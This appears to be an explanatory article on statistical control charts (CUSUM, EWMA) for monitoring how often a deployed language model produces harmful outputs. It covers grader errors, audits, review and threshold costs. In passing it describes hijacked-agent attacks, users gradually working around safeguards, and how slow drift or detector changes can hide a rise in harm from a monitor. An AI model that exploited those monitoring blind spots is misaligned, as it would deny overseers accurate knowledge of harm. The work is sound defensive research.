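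Missed events delay detection much less than false flags do. With a detector that missed half of all events but never raised a false flag, the chart would detect a doubling of the event rate in 16 days.

False flags also matter less when the event is common after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its signal carries about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word), only about a quarter less than the 4.6 for the true labels. But in that model, nearly every token after the onset is a hallucination.

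### Why correcting the estimate does not help the chart

Solving the flagged-rate formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

p = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model graders, with confidence intervals that allow for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. Both methods estimate the grader's errors from a small set of examples with known labels. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 interactions would contain 0.01 true events on average, so the operator would have to collect harmful examples separately.

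The correction removes bias but cannot recover the information lost to the detector's errors. In the running example, it subtracts 100 from the day's flags and divides by 0.899, so a day with 90 flags gives an estimate of −11 true events. The estimate's standard deviation is 11 events, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

*A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (Chen and Yang, 2022) builds this correction into an EWMA chart and tests it at baselines of 5% to 50%. The corrected value is a linear rescaling of the flag, so a corrected chart signals at the same moment as a chart of uncorrected flags whose limit is set for the same false-alarm rate. The correction helps only by setting the limit properly, which an operator can also do by estimating the baseline from flags.

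Even that is difficult here. A set-up period of 100 days yields about 10,000 flags, which gives the baseline flag rate a standard error of 1%, larger than the 0.9% rise that the chart is supposed to detect.

### Measured error rates of automated graders

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of attacks that take over an AI agent. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. But when its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs were attacked, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. At the running example's rate, it would raise about 25,000 false alerts for every true one.

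Some published figures assume that events are much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) warns about this problem and reports the share of correct flags at a rate of harm it describes as realistic. That rate is 8%, which is 8,000 times the running example's baseline.

Sensitivity also varies. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to monitor conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, they caught nearly all.

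In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, three of four graders missed more violations than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed fourteen violations for every false alarm with one prompt, twenty with another, and about five when the prompt included examples. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from grading many responses, disproportionately those that were violations. An operator who codes these blocked responses as 0 will lose some of the most important events.

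Most of these tests use difficult cases, and ordinary traffic is easier. The flagged rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because false flags cannot outnumber all flags. OpenAI's grader flagged roughly two responses in 200,000 for extremism when it graded GPT-5.2, so its specificity in that category was probably at least 0.99997. A strong grader with a narrow question can therefore come close to the specificity a chart needs. The flagged rate does not measure how many events such a grader misses.

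### What studies of inspection errors found

Quality engineers have worked on the same problem since long before language models. Case (1980), in *The p Control Chart under Inspection Error*, examined the percentage chart when inspectors pass bad items and reject good ones. As Chen, Chang and Chen (2011), in *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error*, summarize it, Case compared three ways of setting the limits:

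- calculate them from the target rate and ignore the errors
- calculate both the center line and the three-sigma spread from the flagged rate
- calculate them from the target rate, then convert each limit with the flagged-rate formula

Case preferred converting the limits, because this brought the chart's chance of missing each true rate closest to the intended one. However, this method is a poor choice for rare events. In the running example, the daily limit is just under four events, which converts to 103.6 flags. With 100.9 flags expected, the chart would give a false alarm on about two days in five, because the converted limit makes no allowance for random variation in the number of false flags. Calculating the limit from the flagged rate gives a more sensible limit of 131 flags.

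Chen and colleagues extended the problem to products sorted into three grades. In their example, inspectors wrongly put 10% of items into a neighboring grade. This raised a chart's chance of a false alarm per sample from the intended 5% to 65%. Adjusting the expected share of each grade lowered that chance to 4.4%, while adjusting the observed counts lowered it only to 18.7%. They cite a 1991 book by Johnson, Kotz and Wu as saying that inspection errors are hard to avoid, whether people or machines inspect.

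The factory study closest to the running example concerns the cumulative-count chart, which plots the number of items between faults. In *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003), Ranjan, Xie and Goh report that inspection errors can make this chart slower to signal as quality gets worse. Sharma (2003), in *A Study of Properties and Applications of Control Charts*, gives the full figures: a baseline of 50 faults per million items, with inspectors missing 20% of faults and wrongly rejecting 1 good item in 10,000.

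| True faults per million | Average flags to a signal, original limits | Average items to a signal, original limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,213 | 8.7 million |
| 100 | 2,023 | 11.2 million |
| 200 | 1,572 | 6.0 million |

This chart has two limits, so it also signals improvement when a gap is unusually long. When faults become more common, the chart loses more signals from long gaps than it gains from very short ones, so it signals less often. This happens even without inspection errors, but false rejections make it worse because they reduce the change in the gaps.

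Sharma's remedy moves both limits so that the average run length is greatest at the baseline. The chart then runs for an average of 1,862 flags before signaling at 50 faults per million, and 1,641 at 90 per million. It now signals sooner when the fault rate rises, but an 80% increase in faults shortens the average run by only 12%. A CUSUM that detects only increases avoids the original problem because a long gap never triggers a signal, but it has the same loss of evidence.

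Few studies examine CUSUMs with classification errors. In *The Effect of Misclassification Due to Measurement Error on CUSUM Control Charts*, Chakraborty and Khurshid (2017) calculated run lengths for a special distribution of counts used in epidemiology. They found that missed events lengthen the time to a signal. But they applied the flagged-rate formula for a proportion to the parameter of a count, so in their tables a 2% false-positive rate lowers a parameter of 2 to 1.98, although false positives should raise it. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide for a chart of harmful outputs.

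*Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* tested MaxSPRT on reports about pelvic mesh implants, which software had sorted by complaint. The researchers simulated 1,000 versions of the data with plausible sorting errors. All 1,000 produced a signal, 21% earlier than the original data and 17% later. This is reassuring for a strong signal about a common complaint such as pain, but sorting errors can much more easily hide a small rise in a very rare event.

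### When the detector or the traffic changes

On a chart of raw flags, a small change in the detector looks the same as a change in harm. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, the detector in the running example adds ten flags a day, about as many as a twelvefold rise in true events would add. The chart would signal in about 15 days. A fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.45 would completely hide a doubling of harm.

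A change in the mix of harmless traffic can have the same effect, even if the detector stays the same. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector that raised 12 false alerts for every true one flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen to look suspicious. Suppose the running example's detector wrongly flags 0.3% of nurses' questions about overdoses and 0.1% of other harmless requests. If nurses' questions replace 450 of the day's other harmless requests, the detector raises an average of 0.9 more false flags, the same increase in flags that a doubling of harm would cause.

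A new version of the monitored model can also change the grader's accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, its index was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models reversed their true order. These graders judged correctness rather than harm, but the same risk applies whenever the operator releases a new model and keeps the old correction.

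Several precautions help the operator find the cause of a rise in flags.

The first is to freeze the detector, including its prompt and settings, and record the version with every grade. If the detector must change, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side and estimate a new baseline before switching. Sheahan and Carroll found that replacing their GPT-5 grader with one based on o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs in a ranking of models. But a chart depends on the rate of flagged responses, and a new grader could flag 20% more responses from every model without changing their order.

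A fixed audit set shows whether the detector has changed, for instance because a supplier has updated it. The operator stores perhaps 100,000 harmless interactions and a few hundred harmful ones, and runs the detector on them every week. Because the interactions stay the same, a lasting change in the number of flags must come from the detector. Some detectors give different answers to the same input, and running the detector on the set several times at the start shows how much variation to expect.

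If the audit set gives the usual result, the operator can use the same version of the detector to grade a sample from the set-up period and a recent sample. A higher rate in the recent sample suggests that the traffic or the monitored model has changed, and the operator can tell which by reading the flags. With ten extra flags a day, about 11 of the day's 111 flags will be real events if the extra flags are true, and about one if they are false.

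Pinterest's system follows a similar routine. When an alert fires, the system regrades the same items, and experts review the flagged items that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts that the rise is real. Dobi and colleagues add that the false positives are rarely innocent content and usually come close to violating policy. A rise in false flags may therefore deserve attention, even though the chart is not meant to count them.

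In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) propose a CUSUM chart for monitoring the detector itself. The chart compares the probabilities a classifier assigns with the true outcomes and signals when they no longer match. They demonstrate it on a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. Because the method needs true outcomes, the operator of a harm detector would have to keep supplying interactions that people have checked.

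### Reviewing flags a second time

The most effective remedy is to have a person or a stricter model review every flag and to run the CUSUM only on confirmed events. Sharma notes that factories do this routinely, since an inspector who rejects an item will usually check it again. In the running example, one person would need about five hours a day to review about 101 transcripts at three minutes each.

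If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the chart receives 0.9 events a day and detects a doubling in 10.6 days instead of 149. If the reviewer confirms 95% of true events and wrongly confirms 1% of false flags, the chart receives about 0.86 true events and one false one a day, and the delay is 18 days. If the reviewer wrongly confirms only 0.1% of false flags, the delay is 12 days. These error rates are harder to achieve than the same rates on ordinary traffic, because they apply to cases that one detector has already misclassified.

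Review also protects the chart from drift in the first detector. If the detector raises ten extra false flags a day, the reviewer has ten more transcripts to read, but wrongly confirming 1% of them adds only 0.1 false events a day to the chart on average. The reviewer's standards can also drift, so the audit set should pass through both the detector and the reviewer.

A cheaper version grades each flagged interaction again with the same detector. Ho, Trindade and Quinino (2011) designed a control chart around repeated independent classifications, which reduce the effect of errors. If the errors in the running example were independent, requiring two flags would cut false flags from 100 a day to 0.1 and true flags from 0.9 to 0.81. But a language model is likely to make the same mistake twice on the same transcript. If it repeated 10% of its false flags, ten a day would remain. A different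 model, or a prompt that requires specific evidence of harm, is more likely to catch the detector's original mistakes.

### Using the detector's score

Most detectors produce a score before they give a yes-or-no answer, and the score shows which flags deserve more weight. Let L be how many times more common a given score is among harmful interactions than among harmless ones. The CUSUM then adds

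ln((1 − p1 + p1 L) / (1 − p0 + p0 L))

In the running example, a plain flag has an L of 0.9/0.001, or 900, and adds only 0.009 to the chart. A score with an L of 100,000 adds 0.41. At the baseline rate, an interaction with that score is about as likely to be harmful as not. A score with an L of ten million adds 0.69, nearly as much as a confirmed event.

Suppose half of the true events that the detector flags get very high scores, and only 0.1 harmless interactions a day score as high. Weighting flags by score then yields about 37 times as much evidence per day as counting them equally. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the highest scores. An operator who only raised the detector's threshold would detect a doubling in 20 days, although sensitivity would fall to 0.45.

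The best threshold for a chart can therefore be much stricter than the best one for blocking harmful outputs. For the same reason, Youden's index, which Fiedler endorses for choosing graders, can be higher for the worse detector when events are rare. The index is 0.90 for the detector that takes 149 days and 0.45 for the one that takes 20.

Weighting by score requires knowing the ratio L for the highest scores. If only one in a million harmless interactions scores that high, the operator needs millions of them to estimate the rate, plus enough harmful interactions to estimate how often those score as high. The detector's stated confidence can't replace these estimates because it may be poorly calibrated. The image classifier that Franck and colleagues used gave probabilities far too close to 0 and 1 until they recalibrated it. For most operators, a stricter threshold or a second review is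 easier to get right.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

Neither a second review nor a stricter threshold reveals the events the detector misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged interactions can reveal them, but only very slowly at this event rate. The detector misses 0.1 events a day among some 99,900 unflagged interactions, or one in a million, so auditing 1,000 of them every day would find one missed event every 1,000 days on average. Even if the detector stopped catching true events altogether, the audit would find only one every 100 days.

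A chart of confirmed events would reveal such a collapse sooner if someone looked for unusually long gaps between events. At 0.9 confirmed events a day, the chance of none in a five-day period is about 1%. A CUSUM that detects only increases would stay at zero and give no warning.

Audits work better when they concentrate on interactions that score just below the flagging threshold. Suppose 90% of missed events are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged interactions each day. Reading all of those would uncover one missed event every 11 days. Pinterest applies the same principle by sampling items with a probability that depends on their risk score and number of views. It then weights each item by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. A small minimum probability keeps every item eligible, including those with low risk scores.

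That minimum matters because a new kind of harm may get a low score. It also makes the estimate unstable, since one missed event found in a group sampled at 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 events. After finding one, the operator should look for similar cases before changing the estimated sensitivity.

Planting known harmful transcripts in the stream gives a quicker estimate of the detector's sensitivity. If it flags 180 of 200, its estimated sensitivity on that material is 90%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The operator has to remove the planted cases before updating the chart. The operator should also add newly discovered failures to the planted set, because a detector can keep catching old examples while it misses new ones.

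## Running the chart and responding to a signal

A working chart combines a detector, a reviewer, a baseline and a threshold. Suppose the operator in the running example uses the earlier detector (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.999) and has a person review every flag. The reviewer confirms 95% of the true flags and 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, and the chart counts only confirmed events.

### A complete design

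At the baseline rate, the chart receives 0.955 confirmed events a day, of which 0.855 are true and 0.1 are mistakes. If the rate of harmful outputs doubles, the true events double but the mistakes don't, so the chart receives 1.81 confirmed events a day. The operator therefore tunes the chart to a 1.9-fold rise in confirmed events.

Because the monitoring has no planned end, the operator uses a CUSUM instead of MaxSPRT. Each confirmed event adds 1 to the total, and the total falls by 1 for every 74,800 graded interactions. A threshold of 6.8 gives one false alarm a year on average. If the event rate doubles, the chart takes 12 days to signal when the total starts at zero and about 11 days in steady state.

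The chart places each event at its position in the interaction log, so a slow review delays a signal but doesn't otherwise change the chart. Reviewing each day's flags the next morning adds most of a day to the delay. Allowing for error in a baseline estimated from 100 days of data, as described earlier, adds about three more days.

The table compares this design with three variations. All the charts start at zero. About half of the harmful outputs in the last row would have occurred even if the rate had not risen.

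| | Main design | Lower threshold | Ten times the traffic, all graded | Original traffic, 1% graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded interactions a day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Flags to review a day | 101 | 101 | 1,009 | 1 |
| Threshold | 6.8 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| False alarms a year | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Average time to detect a doubling | 12 days | 5 days | 1.9 days | 144 days |
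| Harmful outputs in all traffic before the signal | 24 | 10 | 38 | 290 |

A lower threshold suits an operator when each harmful output has serious consequences. Accepting one false alarm a month means detecting a doubling of the rate about seven days sooner, which prevents about seven extra harmful outputs. But if a single event is bad enough, such as working instructions for a weapon, the operator should investigate every confirmed event without waiting for a signal, about 350 a year at the baseline rate, and use the chart only to learn whether such events have become more common.

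With ten times the traffic, the chart signals sooner, but harm accumulates ten times as fast, so more harmful outputs occur before the signal. Leaving the threshold at 6.8 would keep the number of harmful outputs before a signal at 24, but would produce a false alarm every five weeks. Reviewing 1,009 flags a day would take about 50 hours, so the operator may prefer to keep grading a random 100,000 interactions a day. Detection would then take 12 days again, and the model would produce about 240 harmful outputs in that time.

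Grading 1% of the original traffic makes the chart almost useless, because it signals every 144 days after a doubling and every 365 days without one. Cao (2026) proved in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that, when labels are scarce, the worst-case delay includes both the wait for the next label and the time needed to gather evidence. In the running example, with one label per 100 interactions, the wait for a label is under 90 seconds. The more important wait is for a harmful output to fall into the sample and pass both checks, which takes 55 days on average after a doubling.

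One of Cao's rules labels everything while evidence of a change is accumulating and almost nothing otherwise. The operator could do something similar by grading a 1% sample until a confirmed event appears, then grading all traffic until the total returns to zero. By a rough calculation, with the threshold at 6.8, this would detect a doubling of the event rate in about 126 days and give one false alarm every 30 years. It would require grading about 3.4% of traffic at the baseline rate. Cao also uses changes in the inputs, which can be observed without labels, to trigger labeling, but a harmless change can then cause nearly everything to be labeled.

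### Setting the threshold from costs

One false alarm a year is an arbitrary target. An operator who can put rough prices on false alarms and on harm can calculate a better one. Let F be the cost of investigating a false alarm, H the cost of one day's extra harm after a doubling, and R the number of doublings expected in a year. With the average run length (ARL) and the delay in days, the yearly cost is

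F × 365 / ARL + R × H × delay

In the main design, making the false-alarm interval 1% longer adds about 0.033 days of delay. The cost is therefore lowest when a year's false alarms cost roughly as much as three days of extra harm from each doubling. The next table uses invented dollar figures and assumes one doubling a year and $3,000 per investigation.

| Cost of each extra harmful output | Best threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
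|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10.2 | 9.2 years | 19 days |
| $1,000 | 6.7 | 352 days | 12 days |
| $10,000 | 3.8 | 44 days | 6 days |

The prices needn't be exact, because at $1,000 per harmful output, halving or doubling the best false-alarm interval raises the yearly cost by only about 5 or 6%. Simpson and Keats (1994), in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, found a similar result in a metal foundry example, where a design costing 1.3% more than the minimum raised the average run length to a false alarm from 394 samples to 736 and cut the delay from 7.0 samples to 4.7. They could vary the size and timing of the samples as well as the threshold, so an operator who grades everything has less room for such gains. They recommend finding the cheapest design and then looking for a better one nearby.

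*Economically Optimum Design of Cusum Charts* (1973) presented a method for minimizing long-run costs. Many later papers use a 1986 formula by Lorenzen and Vance, which also includes the costs of sampling, searching and repair. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, showed that this formula is wrong for charts that carry evidence forward from earlier samples, because their detection delay depends on the running total when the change occurs. In their tests on EWMA charts, the formula's result differed from the simulated cost by up to 20%. Most of the largest errors came from processes that broke down about every 13 samples, so the error should be much smaller for a rate that doubles once a year. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulating the costs instead, and 10,000 simulated cycles were enough. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of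 the CUSUM chart* (2024) still builds on the 1986 formula.

The cheapest chart may give so many false alarms that people stop trusting it. At $10,000 per harmful output, the operator gets eight false alarms for every real doubling. Simpson and Keats report that Woodall made this objection to purely economic designs in 1986, warning that frequent false alarms lead people to adjust a process that is working properly. A cap on false alarms is therefore sensible even when a chart with more of them would cost less.

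### Checking the events and the grader

Even with the main design, about half of all signals are false if the rate doubles once a year. Errors in the data cause further false signals. EUROCAT (2008), a European network of birth-defect registries, has a protocol for investigating clusters of cases. Its statistical test is not a CUSUM, but its steps for following up a signal also apply well to CUSUM charts.

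Registry staff confirm the diagnoses, remove duplicates and check that the families live in the region. They then ask whether the cases have similar diagnoses or come from one hospital, whether other regions have a cluster at the same time, and when the increase began. They look for possible causes later because, as Elisabeth Robert-Gnansia explains in an appendix, most clusters are artefacts or have technical explanations. She describes only one routine investigation that led to a possible environmental cause, a Swedish study that linked heart malformations to chlorinated drinking water.

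The operator's equivalent of confirming diagnoses is rereading the confirmed events behind the signal. There are usually around 20, so this takes about an hour. Removing a single duplicate can bring the total back below the threshold. However, the operator has to apply the same standard to the baseline period. EUROCAT warns about clusters that include mild malformations the baseline left out.

If the remaining events all come from one customer, language or product, the cause is probably local. If they have increased everywhere at once, the grader may be causing the increase, and the operator should run it on the audit set described earlier.

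Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, automated this check for a language model (the judge) that rates another model's answers. The judge regularly scores a fixed set of answers that people have already labeled, and a second alarm monitors these scores. Li attributes the main alarm to the judge if the second alarm goes off before it or within a set number of items after it.

Li tested the rule on two real changes to a judge. The rule detected a switch to a newer Gemini version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to a change in the product. When a stricter scoring prompt distorted the main monitor, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. But Li's judge gave every answer a quality score, so each item carried some information. For rare harms, the fixed set needs many borderline cases, because a small change in the grader may not affect its verdict on clear ones.

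### Estimating when the rate rose and by how much

Knowing when the rate rose helps the operator connect the rise with a release or a change in traffic. The simplest estimate of that date, which Page suggested in 1954, is the last time the total was at zero. Maximum likelihood estimation instead uses the starting time with the highest GLR score.

Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, used simulation to compare the last zero with the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a baseline rate of 10% and a chart tuned to 13%. The last zero was closer on average when the rate rose to exactly 13%. After larger rises, it was too early and the maximum-likelihood estimate was slightly too late. The total seldom returns to zero after a large rise, so the last zero tends to fall before the rise. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM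 Procedure*, found some bias even when the change matched the chart's reference value. Emura and Ho propose a weighted average that relies on the last zero when the fitted rate is close to the target and on maximum likelihood otherwise.

Suppose the CUSUM total last left zero 12 days before the signal, with 9 confirmed events in the first 6.5 days and 14 in the last 5.5. A rise that began 12 days before the signal gets a GLR score of 4.5, and one that began 5.5 days before it gets 5.0. The data are only 1.6 times as probable under the later date, so the operator should look for causes at both dates.

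Dividing the confirmed events by the time since the last zero gives 23/12, or 1.9 a day. This estimate tends to be too high, because a chart signals only when the count is high. The total falls by 1.34 a day, so to reach 6.8 after T days above zero it needs a rate of at least

1.34 + 6.8/T

A false alarm ten days after the last zero therefore gives an estimate of at least two confirmed events a day, about twice the baseline, even though the event rate has not changed. Maximum likelihood makes the bias worse because it also selects the starting time with the strongest evidence of an increase. In this example it gives 2.5 a day.

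Only data that did not contribute to the signal give an unbiased estimate of the event rate. Ten more days at the doubled rate would yield about 18 confirmed events, which gives an estimate with a relative standard error of 24%. An operator who grades only a sample of interactions can get an estimate sooner by grading stored, ungraded interactions from the same period.

### Acting and restarting

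The response should depend on the possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence. The operator can undo a recent change to the system prompt before the investigation is complete, because this causes little disruption, but should be more certain before withdrawing a model from service. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes running a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that checks medical AI systems. A signal would prompt a review of the system, the judge, its scoring rules and the mix of patients. The paper warns that switching off the judge may remove a safeguard if it also blocks unsafe outputs.

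After a repair, the operator restarts the chart with a head start of 3.4, half the threshold. If the repair failed and the rate is still doubled, the chart signals again in about 7.5 days, compared with 12 without the head start. If the repair worked, there is about an 8% chance that the head start leads to a false alarm before the total reaches zero. A repair that changes the model substantially may also require a new baseline. Xie similarly says that calibration may need rebuilding after a detected change.

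When nobody finds a cause, the best policy is to keep the investigation open and not reset the total. At the baseline rate, the total will fall back to zero in about 18 days on average, and the operator can then close the signal as a probable false alarm. At the doubled rate, the total will keep climbing by about 0.5 a day.

### How charts fail in use

The table lists common failures and their symptoms in the main design.

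| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The baseline comes from an earlier model | Signals soon after every restart if the new model's normal rate is higher; a total that is nearly always at zero if it is lower |
| The definition of an event has changed | A jump on the date of the change, in all products and languages at once |
| Someone resets the chart without finding a cause | Signals about every 12 days instead of once a year |
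| People have stopped responding to signals | Signals with no recorded finding, and longer waits before anyone reads the events |
| Events reach the chart late or out of order | A growing backlog of flags, or many events with the same date |

An outdated baseline that is too high is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose a new model produces one harmful output every two days, half the old rate. If its rate later doubles, it will only match the old baseline, so the old chart will signal only about once a year. One warning sign is that the total spends more time at zero, about 61% of the time when the true rate has halved, compared with 29% when the baseline is right.

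*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes several problems with running 261 Bernoulli CUSUMs on Bavarian hospital records, using baselines from the year before. Official outcome definitions can change between years, which makes the old baseline unreliable. One hospital treated many more patients than in the previous year, so its threshold was probably too low. The records also gave the date of documentation instead of the date of treatment, and staff sometimes documented several patients at once.

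Of the 261 charts, 34 signaled. At the intended false-alarm probability of 5%, about 13 would signal by chance, but the true probability was higher at some small hospitals. Hubig and colleagues reset every chart to zero after a signal, and seven hospitals then signaled again for delays before hip-fracture surgery. They suspect these hospitals had a lasting problem. They note that resetting to zero is appropriate only after someone has investigated and corrected the process, which is hard to ensure in hospitals. They suggest restarting above zero instead.

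In birth-defect registries, better detection can look like a true rise in cases. Recorded urinary malformations rose steeply from the early 1980s because ultrasound scans found them earlier. EUROCAT's protocol has separate outcome codes for changes in definitions, reporting and prenatal detection.

EUROCAT also has a code for clusters on which the local registry sent no report. An operator could use a similar code to see how often people ignore signals. Rerunning the chart with new settings until the signal disappears is another way of ignoring it. EUROCAT forbids the equivalent practice of trying different time periods until a cluster disappears.

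Poorly designed alarms make people more likely to ignore signals. Li repeated a 5% significance test on recent data after every new observation, which Li calls standard industry practice, and got false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected one real change in the judge only 8% of the time.

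### Published uses on language-model systems

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a CUSUM of harmful outputs from a deployed language model, though developers may run such charts privately. OpenAI has published rates that compare one model with another, not a running chart. Pinterest's daily monitoring is closer, but it measures content on a platform rather than a model's outputs.

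Several papers use sequential detection inside a single conversation or answer. *SafeDream* (2026) runs a CUSUM on risk scores from successive turns to catch a user gradually working around a model's safeguards. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* does the same with the words of one answer, and Schirmer and colleagues also monitor single outputs as the model generates them. These methods can stop one bad conversation, but they don't show whether bad conversations have become more common.

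*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports the nearest published test on a rate of about 1%. A semantic cache saves money by reusing a language model's old answer when a new question is similar enough. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a model that checks whether the old answer fits, using customer-support messages that two companies received on Twitter between 2014 and 2017. In one company's stream, the share of borderline matches with a reusable answer rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period. On that stream, training the checking model on the earlier data made it perform worse.

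A Page–Hinkley test on the labels flagged the rise at item 664 of 1,106. In its usual form, this test is a CUSUM. Its settings here correspond to a threshold of eight events and a target rate of about twice the baseline. At a steady rate of 5.2%, a chart with these settings would signal after roughly 220 items, so the rate probably rose partway through the test period.

The test gave no alarm on the other company's stable stream, but that stream had only 1,870 items. By the formulas given earlier, a chart with these settings would average tens of thousands of items between false alarms, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the settings are sound. Xin and Abouelseoud call the monitor a prototype and tested it only on past data, and it counts reusable answers rather than harms.

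In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) examined when to update a baseline. They simulated five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another, then summarized the group's behavior at each step as one number. A chart with fixed three-sigma limits signaled repeatedly as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. A chart that recalculated its limits from the last 200 steps avoided most of these false alarms.

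Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a useless stock phrase in up to 75% of its replies. When this change took place over 10 steps, the adaptive chart clearly detected it. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the behavior and the chart largely missed the change, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their charts are not CUSUMs, but any chart that keeps updating its baseline from recent data can absorb a slow rise into that baseline. An operator can limit this risk by setting a new baseline only after a known change, such as a model release, and by comparing each new baseline with the first one.
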